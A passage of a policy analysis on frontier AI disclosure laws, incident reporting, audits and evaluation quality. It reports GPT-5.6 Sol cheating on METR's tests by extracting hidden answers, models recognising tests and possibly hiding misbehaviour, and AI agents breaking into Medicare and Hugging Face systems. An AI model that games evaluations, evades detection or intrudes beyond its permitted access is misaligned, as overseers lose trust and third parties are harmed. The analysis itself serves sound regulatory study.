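The framework describes what the developer plans to do, and the system card summarizes the developer's risk assessments and their results. The developer may publish the system card on the day of release, in which case the regulator sees it at the same time as the first users. If the developer makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

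Much information stays hidden under SB 53, because the developer publishes only summaries and can remove material when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law gives the state no express right to read that version, though the attorney general could presumably seek it in a lawsuit. These rules address the trade-secret objection, perhaps too generously, because the developer initially decides what counts as a secret.

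Disclosure is a small burden for companies that already publish such documents. The California Legislature found that the major developers were publishing them, though not all consistently, and it lets developers put the required facts in an ordinary system card.

These duties also govern conduct, since a large developer must follow its own framework and can be fined if it doesn't. This makes a careful company's promises enforceable, but it gives every company a reason to promise less, and none of the three states sets a minimum level of safety.

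The European code requires more detail about a company's organization. Signatories' frameworks must specify who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the process works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted to interpreting this commitment and includes a checklist.

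In the United States, developers could object that forced publication is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment probably barred California from making social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court saw these reports as opinions on contested subjects, which a state has much less power to compel than plain commercial facts. A company's account of which risks are catastrophic is closer to an opinion than a model's release date or test score is, so a requirement to publish that account is more open to challenge. SB 53 reduces the problem somewhat by letting each developer choose its own capability levels.

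### Confidential reports

A system card published at release comes too late to warn anyone about a model's earlier use inside the company. California, New York and Illinois therefore require large developers to send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. If a developer starts using a powerful new model the day after it files, officials may not learn of it for almost three months. California lets the developer choose a different reasonable schedule, while in New York and Illinois officials must agree to the change.

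The federal government used to require more information from developers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make developers report training runs above its compute thresholds. They had to describe their current and planned training, who owned the model weights, how they protected the weights, and how the model performed in safety tests. Officials could therefore have learned about a very large model before it was finished. The reporting burden was small, but the requirement rested on an executive order rather than a statute about AI, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

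Developers in the EU must notify the AI Office without delay when a model will be classed as a systemic risk, according to EUbusiness. Signatories of the code also send the office their frameworks and a report on each of these models. European officials can therefore see material that American state officials may get only in redacted form.

A rival or a foreign intelligence service would want to steal a collection of such reports, because it might describe the weaknesses of models that nobody outside the company has seen. The states exempt the reports from public-records laws, and California and Illinois limit access to officials with a specific need to know. California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which usually deals with fires, floods and earthquakes but has to protect these reports from professional spies. Asking for summaries reduces what a thief can take, but officials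 then learn only what the developer chose to include.

### Incident reports

Regulators learn from incident reports about things that have already gone wrong. The three states use nearly the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers actual catastrophic harm, as well as death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or unauthorized access to its weights. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test meant to provoke it.

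If a thief copied the weights of a frontier model and nobody got hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft in any of the three states, although the copy could do great harm later. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has a wider definition, under which property damage is enough. The European code treats stolen weights as a serious security breach and gives signatories five days to report it.

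Except in cases of deception, the state definition also leaves out most near misses, which Kolt and colleagues particularly wanted developers to share. The narrow definition spares developers paperwork, but small failures are common and catastrophes are hopefully very rare. A legislature that wants to learn from incident reports may therefore receive too few to learn anything.

Deadlines also matter. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. Illinois gives them 72 hours from when they learn enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer can't delay the deadline by putting off its own conclusion. Reports written in three days will contain mistakes, and all three states let developers amend them.

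Critics of state laws complain about duplicate reporting. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a growing patchwork of state rules, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's version another unique state standard. The complaint is somewhat overstated for these three laws because their definitions match, so a developer can write one report and send it to each state by the shortest deadline. It is fair as a prediction, since the burden would grow quickly if ten more states each changed the definition.

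The states have also planned for a federal system. In California and New York, officials may let a developer meet the incident-reporting requirement by following an equivalent federal rule, though New York still requires a copy of each report. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires equivalent independent audits.

The individual reports stay confidential, so other researchers and the public learn little from them. Officials must publish anonymized, combined information each year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

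### Whistleblowers and customers

Employees can reveal what a company has left out of its reports as soon as they find out about it. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish or silence a covered employee who tells the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who reports a concern, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

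Covered employees have strong protection. If an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Illinois copied most of the chapter but left this provision out.

Few people qualify, however, because both states protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a falsified test has to rely on general whistleblower law. RAISE has no whistleblower section, but it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic had recommended such a ban partly because it could bring employees who expose lies about safety under existing whistleblower protections, since they would be reporting a crime or violation.

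The EU has opened several channels of this kind. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure whistleblower tool for people who work with model providers. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains how firms that build products on someone else's model can complain if they think its provider has broken the rules. A company that sells a medical chatbot, for example, may well notice that the model's documentation is wrong before any official does.

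Insider reporting channels cost governments and developers little, but regulators can't control when information will arrive. A regulator learns of a problem only if an insider notices it, understands it and is willing to risk reporting it. Insiders can also be wrong, so somebody has to check what they say.

### Independent audits

From January 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from transparency to verification.

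The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, or forbid notes and copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

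State officials get the auditor's conclusion without all the evidence behind it. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state emergency agency and the attorney general. The Illinois General Assembly allows the same redactions if officials ask for the report.

The audit is also limited in scope. If a company's framework requires a particular biology test before each release, the auditor can confirm that the company ran the test, but the act does not require the auditor to judge whether the test could detect a dangerous model. A developer with a weak framework could pass by following it. And because audits are annual, a lapse just after one audit may go unreported for a year or more.

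The developer pays for the audit and chooses the auditor. Neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has the same weakness, and far fewer people could do the job in AI.

### Compulsory questions and government tests

A compulsory request lets a regulator choose the questions. On August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to make such requests of model providers, and it used that power within the month. One set of questions covered the safety and security of models, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor joined informal talks with the office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's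 First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the first requests went out on August 24; Mondaq gives August 29. The earlier date fits better with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, where the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that week that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time. She did not name the companies.

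The office titled its letters "Simple request for information". For AI systems, Mondaq explains, the recipient may decline to answer a simple request. But The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* reports that providers of general-purpose models can be fined just for refusing a request, or for giving an incorrect or misleading answer.

Even when companies are required to answer, getting information from them takes time. Arab 48 reported that on October 11, about seven weeks after the first letters, the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November. Officials also have to know enough to ask the right question, because a company can answer truthfully without mentioning a problem nobody asked about.

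The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, can compel companies to hand over documents without any new AI statute. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. But the FTC investigates possible violations of the laws it enforces, so it may not ask the questions a legislature would ask before writing a safety rule.

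If the answers are not good enough, the AI Office can test the model itself. To do so, it can require access, including to source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes. The European Commission has set out procedures for obtaining access and appointing independent experts to do the testing. The AI Office can also demand corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

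These powers matter because the Commission previously depended on developers' consent to get access to their models. In May 2026 OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had also met with Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview but did not yet have access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that only Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly. The institute had also needed Anthropic's consent.

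Testing in the United States also depends on developers' consent. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, still works through voluntary agreements. These agreements allow work to begin without a new law, and engineers may talk more freely to a partner than to an investigator. But a company can decline to sign, delay access or end the arrangement, and it is most likely to do so when it has something to hide.

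Officials can learn directly what a model can do from government tests, but not from a developer's summary. But the tests cover only the version the testers receive and the dangers they think to look for. They also require expensive staff, time before release and very good security. The Decoder reports that the Commission's spokesman offered no specifics when journalists asked how it would keep access to a powerful hacking model out of the wrong hands.

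### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works in a developer's offices can see a model while it is still being trained, watch how managers respond to a bad test result and question the engineer who ran the test. American bank supervisors have long kept examiners in the largest banks for similar reasons. *From Principles to Rules* suggested that some AI regulators might work this way.

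In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators from outside organizations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. None of the state laws compared here requires such evaluators.

An embedded evaluator could learn of a problem within hours, whereas an Illinois auditor might report it a year later. But a government might not learn what the evaluator found, because a private evaluator's contract with the company may forbid telling officials anything without permission. If lawmakers want to use what evaluators find, they need to give evaluators a legal right to report serious dangers and protect those who do.

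A large developer could easily afford the evaluators' salaries. Security is a harder problem, because each evaluator needs access to some of the company's most valuable secrets, and every extra person with access is another target for bribery or theft. Evaluators may also come to share the views of the staff they work alongside. Bank supervisors worry about this too, and some move their examiners to a different bank every few years. Rotation would be hard to copy in an industry with fewer than a dozen frontier companies, most of which would like to hire the evaluators.

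## Judging whether the information is good enough to write rules on

California's legislators wrote their reason for passing SB 53 into the bill. They found that some developers' voluntary reports were not "consistent and sufficient", and that reporting had to be mandatory, standardized and objective to provide "timely and accurate information". (*OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and cases, reproduces the passage.)

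Five tests can help judge whether what developers report is good enough to base a rule on. Information is accurate if a competent person who measured again would get about the same answer. It is complete if it includes the facts that would change the decision, and timely if it arrives while officials can still act on it. It is comparable if a word or number means the same thing at every company, and independent if someone other than the developer produced or checked it.

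### One model, three measurements

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*).

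METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the results with those attempts excluded and with them counted as successes.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Covered by a 40-hour trigger? |
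|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

The last column applies an invented rule that requires an outside audit before release for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method but covered under the other two. The two higher figures are extrapolations, because none of the tasks takes a person much longer than a day. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

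Lawmakers could write the scoring method into the rule, which would at least give a definite answer. But if cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats a lot gets a lower score and may escape the audit, although its cheating is a good reason to audit it. If cheating counts as success, a model that steals the answers gets credit for engineering skill it didn't show.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

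Benchmarks can also be wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised researchers to replace that popular coding test, which was increasingly contaminated, with SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew this recommendation in July, after its audit of SWE-bench Pro, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some tasks are too strict, too vague or misleading because they come from real software projects. A separate audit of the whole set, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the unsolvable share at 15% to 24%. Some tasks accepted a solution only if it used exactly the same names as the original programmers' code.

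If the tests for 30% of the tasks rejected every correct solution, a model could score above 70% only by memorizing or copying answers. A legal trigger set at 75% would then apply only to models that had done so. OpenAI warns that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases.

The International AI Safety Report found that some models can also detect when someone is testing them. METR saw Sol reason about its test environment. Sol's open misbehavior reassured METR somewhat, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behavior too. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. So a regulator who sees fewer reports of misbehavior each year can't assume that models are getting safer.

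### What developers leave out

The broadest measure of disclosure is an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much compute its final training run used. The average score was just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 36, so the companies that matter most to a frontier law disclose somewhat less than the overall average suggests.

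Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use the models after release. The lack of compute figures complicates matters for lawmakers who use training compute to decide when rules apply. AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Most companies published test results, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

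The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Wan and colleagues describe this as a deterioration, but they had also changed many of the indicators and added companies, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) rightly advises care with the comparison. A score of 40 also doesn't mean that lawmakers lack 60% of the information they need, because the index gives credit for disclosing water use and data workers' pay, which are irrelevant to a rule about biological weapons.

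A company can also publish what the law requires and tell readers very little. California's AB 2013 requires developers to describe their training data. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted disclosures, but Google's was one brief statement covering all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. An official who checked only whether the documents existed would count all three companies as compliant.

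Documents also become incomplete when a provider changes a model after release. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine providers on whether they disclose such changes. They earned 44% of the available points on average, and OpenAI scored highest with 62%.

Developers also revise their safety frameworks, and SB 53 requires large developers to justify material changes to theirs. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of these frameworks one commitment at a time, then checked whether a reader could have learned of each change from the developer's own account of the revision. The eight revisions that came with an account contained 392 material changes. The accounts failed to identify 64% of these changes. They named only the general kind of change for 34% and did not mention the other 30%.

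Google DeepMind revised a threshold for AI that speeds up research. The old wording was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". DeepMind removed the number and the dates, although it said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The accounts left out 70% of these changes and 52% of those that strengthened a commitment. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw a similar trend in July 2026. They accused four leading developers of "moving the goalposts" and gave no company more than a C+, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

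Zhu's study shows a weakness in SB 53, though it does not fully test compliance with the law. The accounts left out 60% of changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five afterwards. There is no sign of improvement, but eight revisions are too few to prove that the law had no effect. Under the law, a developer can justify a revision in general terms without listing what changed. Zhu would require a list of every material change or a marked-up copy of the old text. Anthropic publishes such copies for most of its revisions but did not publish one for the largest.

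Zhu found no account of four revisions by xAI. The latest made 44 material changes in June 2026, after SB 53 took effect. Zhu does not say that xAI broke the law, and SB 53 does not define "material modification", but California's attorney general would have good reason to ask whether it did.

Anthropic's Claude models did much of the classification in this study, including for Anthropic's own frameworks, and only Zhu checked it by hand. The models' classifications often differed on whether an account had announced a change or only hinted at it. They matched much more often on which changes an account had left out entirely, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64% figure.

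### How late the news arrives

On June 18, 2026 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in an internal test broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and read some non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Its security team had documented the incident by August 12, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, and OpenAI emailed the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the break-in.

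OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

California's deadline of 15 days after discovery would have required a report by August 27, still 70 days after the break-in. A 72-hour deadline, like those in New York and Illinois, would have shortened the gap to 58 days. The vetoed SB 1047 also had a 72-hour deadline, which the law firm ZwillGen lists among the stricter requirements that SB 53 left out.

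Deadlines of this kind don't make developers discover incidents sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the Medicare incident only because it had begun a broad review of its models' past activity after its agents attacked another company in July. A law meant to catch such cases sooner would have to require developers to monitor their agents or regularly review the logs.

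The Medicare incident probably did not count under these laws. Nobody was hurt or killed, nobody stole a model's weights, and there are no reports that the agent deceived OpenAI when it got around the portal's controls. The European code's deadlines apply to serious incidents, and Australian officials rated this one as low impact. Even if it had counted in California, OpenAI would have had to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which has no duty to tell the Australian government. A law meant to protect the victims of such incidents would need a separate duty to notify them.

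Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was the victim of the July attack and disclosed it on July 16, three days after it ended. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company worked out on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. A duty to report an incident upon discovering it would not have applied to OpenAI before July 20. Regulators therefore need reports from victims as well as developers, and someone who can match the two.

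Other cases came out later. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, according to the Anadolu Agency. The disclosure came at least three months after the first breach. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a page on the small Ukrainian news site bzh.life. The page calls the Gemini case the first of its kind, which can't be right if Anthropic's incidents began in April.

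The cluster of disclosures is hard to interpret because agents may have started misbehaving more in 2026, or companies may have started looking for misbehavior. A legislator who counts incidents by the date of disclosure would see a sudden crisis in late summer, though several of the events took place in spring. SB 53 won't soon settle the question for the public, because individual reports stay confidential.

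### Comparing one developer with another

A monitor can read a reasoning model's chain of thought, the steps it writes out before answering, to look for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish measurements of how well this works. One is uplift, roughly how much better the monitor does when it can see the reasoning. But *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that Anthropic defines and measures these properties differently from OpenAI. If one company reports a higher figure, a regulator can't tell whether that company's model is easier to monitor or its definition is looser. A regulator who set a minimum uplift would therefore hold one of them to a stricter standard without knowing which.

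The Transparency Index avoids some of this by asking the same questions about every company. But seven companies wrote the reports that the researchers scored, while the researchers wrote the other six, and Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. The scores also go out of date quickly. In Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), OpenAI's score is for o3 and Anthropic's is for Claude 4, and both models have since had several successors.

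Definitions fixed in law would be slow to change. SWE-bench Pro went from recommended to discredited in five months, much faster than a legislature would have amended a statute that named it. Reporting results under several scoring methods may be an easier remedy. METR's report on Sol gave the result under all three, so readers could use whichever suited their purpose. A law could require developers to do the same wherever the choice of method makes a large difference, and let an agency choose one common method for comparisons.

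### Who does the measuring

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Regulators have good reason to care about this number, because if AI does most of the work of building better AI, it could improve much faster than laws can change. But Anthropic chose what counts as leading, and it acknowledges that its own models made the ratings.

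A company might overstate the share to impress investors or understate it to avoid new rules. An outsider could check it by rating a sample of the same tasks from the original records, but would need access to some of the company's most sensitive work.

The 26% figure is also easy to overinterpret. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and people did the remaining 74% at their usual speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), well short of double. Anthropic could therefore consistently report that Claude leads a quarter of its research and that the pace of progress has not doubled. A law about automated research would have to specify whether it applies to the share of research AI leads or to the pace of progress.

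Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that companies increasingly use their most capable models internally to automate research, with limited external oversight and little guidance on what to disclose. They propose that developers report on these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Congress may go further. According to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico reported that month that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting her federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build new models.

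An outside evaluator is not always fully independent either. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR was candid about this, and a regulator could require every outside report to state who could have changed it.

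Independence also doesn't guarantee accuracy. METR was more independent than any developer testing its own model, but its three estimates still differed by a factor of more than 20. OpenAI had an obvious interest in coding benchmarks, yet it published the audit that discredited a benchmark it had recommended.

### Whether governments can use what they receive

OpenAI's email about Medicare arrived at 2.42am in an inbox for security reports from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on the fifth day and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute found out on the ninth day, and the institute was told only after a minister's aide asked whether anyone had contacted it.

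Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized OpenAI for the delay and for using a public mailbox. Both complaints seem fair, since a company that has broken into a government system should phone someone. But more staff would not necessarily have helped, because Services Australia already had a 24-hour security center. Nobody had decided in advance who should be told about an incident involving AI. Governments can fix that cheaply by keeping a contact on duty at all times, with a list of people they must call.

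If ten large developers each sent a state a routine summary of internal risks every quarter, officials would receive 40 a year. A small team could read them all, but checking them would be much harder. To notice that DeepMind had dropped a number from its threshold, somebody had to compare two long documents line by line. Zhu's study traced 710 commitments this way with the help of AI. An agency could use AI too, but it would often be relying on a model made by one of the companies it was checking.

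### When imperfect information is good enough

For many decisions, poor information is better than none, as supporters of information duties can reply. Services Australia had only OpenAI's own account, received months after the event, but that was enough for the agency to start an investigation and then take an old website offline. If the warning had turned out to be false, the agency could have switched the site back on.

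A test that finds no dangerous ability can be weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a new model can help an amateur make a pathogen. Their test misses this ability half the time but never raises a false alarm. If the test finds the ability, they know the model is dangerous. If it finds nothing, the chance of danger falls only to about 5% (0.05 ÷ 0.95). If the model recognizes the test and hides the ability nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 9%.

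So a weak test can justify a closer look, a warning or a request for more information, but not removing safeguards or exempting a model from a rule. For those decisions, poor information may be worse than none, because officials who have no test result know they haven't checked. In the earlier example with sixty models, a screening test had to detect three-quarters of the dangerous ones just to match a crude compute rule.

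A measurement is good enough for a numerical trigger if the threshold falls outside the range of disagreement. METR's results don't establish whether Sol is above 40 hours, but they are good enough for a trigger at 4 hours. The bottom of the lowest interval is 5 hours, so Sol would be covered however METR scored the cheating. But a trigger that low would make the rule broader, because it would also cover many less capable models.

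## Turning evidence into a binding rule

In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a 32-step simulated cyberattack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next month, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. Lawmakers now had firmer public evidence about hacking than about biological weapons or loss of control. Cyber risk is therefore a good case for seeing how much of a binding rule can be based on evidence and how much legislators must decide for themselves.

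### What the simulated attack establishes

One success is enough to show that a model can carry an attack through 32 steps, but ten attempts are too few to show how often it will. With 3 successes in 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, and with 6 in 10, from 26% to 88%. If the two versions were equally skilled, a gap of three or more successes would still appear by chance about a quarter of the time, so the results are weak evidence that the success rate doubled in a month.

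They also don't show how the model would do against a network whose staff are watching for intruders. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose the 32 steps are equally hard and independent. A model that finishes 30% of the time would then succeed at about 96% of individual steps, and one that finishes 60% of the time at about 98%. If defenders could lower the success rate per step to 90%, by closing stolen accounts or disconnecting machines, the model would finish only about 3% of the time. With twenty attempts, an attacker would still have roughly an even chance of getting through at least once, though each failure would give the defenders another warning.

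Some of the missing evidence came that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into two real systems, Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal. But the Medicare portal was an old website, and neither case shows that a model could break into a bank or a power company that expected an attack. This evidence can justify testing models and restricting who uses them, but legislators can't use it to estimate how much damage to expect.

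### Anthropic's turn to binding rules

Mythos Preview changed what Anthropic asked of governments. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that disclosure was the right policy while the risks were unclear, and that binding rules are now due. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help make biological weapons, but didn't know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then could easily have imposed pointless requirements and missed the worst risks. Amodei cites Hayek's objection and Collingridge's dilemma as reasons for caution. Anthropic therefore backed disclosure laws, including the three state ones, hoping the evidence they produced would later let legislators "precisely target the most concerning risks".

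Amodei supports this with Anthropic's experience under its own Responsible Scaling Policy. He writes that the company has repeatedly seen requirements of little importance take up most of the compliance work, while the policy left out some of the biggest risks. He puts the share of work at 95%, apparently as an illustration. A company can rewrite its own policy far more easily than a legislature can rewrite a statute. Anthropic's experience is rare inside evidence that detailed early rules go wrong, though it comes from a company arguing about its own regulation.

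Amodei would base the binding stage on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. Frontier models would undergo technical testing and auditing, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed. If AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than airplanes, he expects stricter measures may be necessary, but he doesn't want to write them yet.

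The argument is weakest where it moves from one risk to several. Mythos Preview is evidence about hacking. Amodei says only that he believes risks from biological weapons may soon follow, and that serious risks from autonomous AI may not be far behind. He thinks binding rules should wait until a risk is well defined. Cyber risk met that standard in 2026, but the others may not have. In his defense, requiring tests for the other dangers does limited harm if they turn out to be remote, because the power to block a model matters only once a test finds a danger.

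### What Anthropic's framework would require

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published alongside the essay, sets out the proposal in detail. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, but the revenue and spending test excludes small companies.

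The framework names four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Developers would test for each of them, publish a safety framework and system cards, and report on their overall risk at least every six months. Within six months of the law's passage, they would also have to start bringing in at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would read the unredacted reports, work with the developer's most capable models and publish a review that includes any disagreements with the developer. It would have to keep trade secrets confidential, but the developer generally could not restrict anything else it published, a freedom METR did not have when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI.

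Anthropic admits that a mature field of independent evaluators does not exist yet. It also worries that developers will choose the least demanding evaluator, and suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

Amodei's essay says the government should have the power to block or deter a release, while the framework sets out a range of options and allows lawmakers to begin with a lighter version. Under the framework's main option, an agency could act if the developer has not published the required documents, if its evaluator was biased or unqualified, if the evaluator lacked time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place. The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

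Lawmakers could limit this power by making the agency go to court for each remedy, or by forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk. The second limit would protect companies from an official with a grudge. But if a developer and a lenient evaluator both found a model acceptable, a government scientist with good reason to disagree could not stop it.

The framework also differs from aviation regulation in its timing. An airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design. Under the framework, a developer publishes a system card when it releases a model for general use. The evaluator reviews the company's reports at intervals, so the outside review may come months after release. The framework also isn't especially strict about reporting incidents, since its 15-day deadline matches the longest of the state deadlines.

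### Where the decisive evidence came from

Amodei expected disclosure laws to produce the evidence for targeted rules, but the evidence he cites came from voluntary testing. Anthropic learned what Mythos Preview could do through its own tests, which it would have run without any law. Britain's institute then tested the model with Anthropic's consent. Of the three state disclosure laws, only California's had taken effect by that spring, and Anthropic had been publishing system cards long before it did. The European Union's duties were also in force, yet in May the Commission still had no access to the model.

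So information came before the proposal for a targeted rule, consistent with the general argument, but legal duties to disclose had little to do with it. The information came from testing, and it became public because Anthropic was willing to share the results. The company had reasons to share them, since it wanted regulation and news of a model that finds critical software flaws also advertises a powerful product.

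A developer without those reasons might have said nothing. Disclosure laws are mainly meant for such developers, and the Mythos episode doesn't show whether the laws work on them. To get a similar finding from a less willing company, lawmakers would need to require particular tests and publication of the results, and give government testers a right of access.

### The federal proposals

A June 2026 executive order from the Trump administration asks some companies to voluntarily give the government 30 days to review frontier models before release, Mitchell reports in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

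On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. They argued that AI policy can last only if both parties write it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft already provided for independent verification organizations, private bodies that would check developers' safety work, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* reports that the co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including the Democrat Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the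 basis for productive dialogue".

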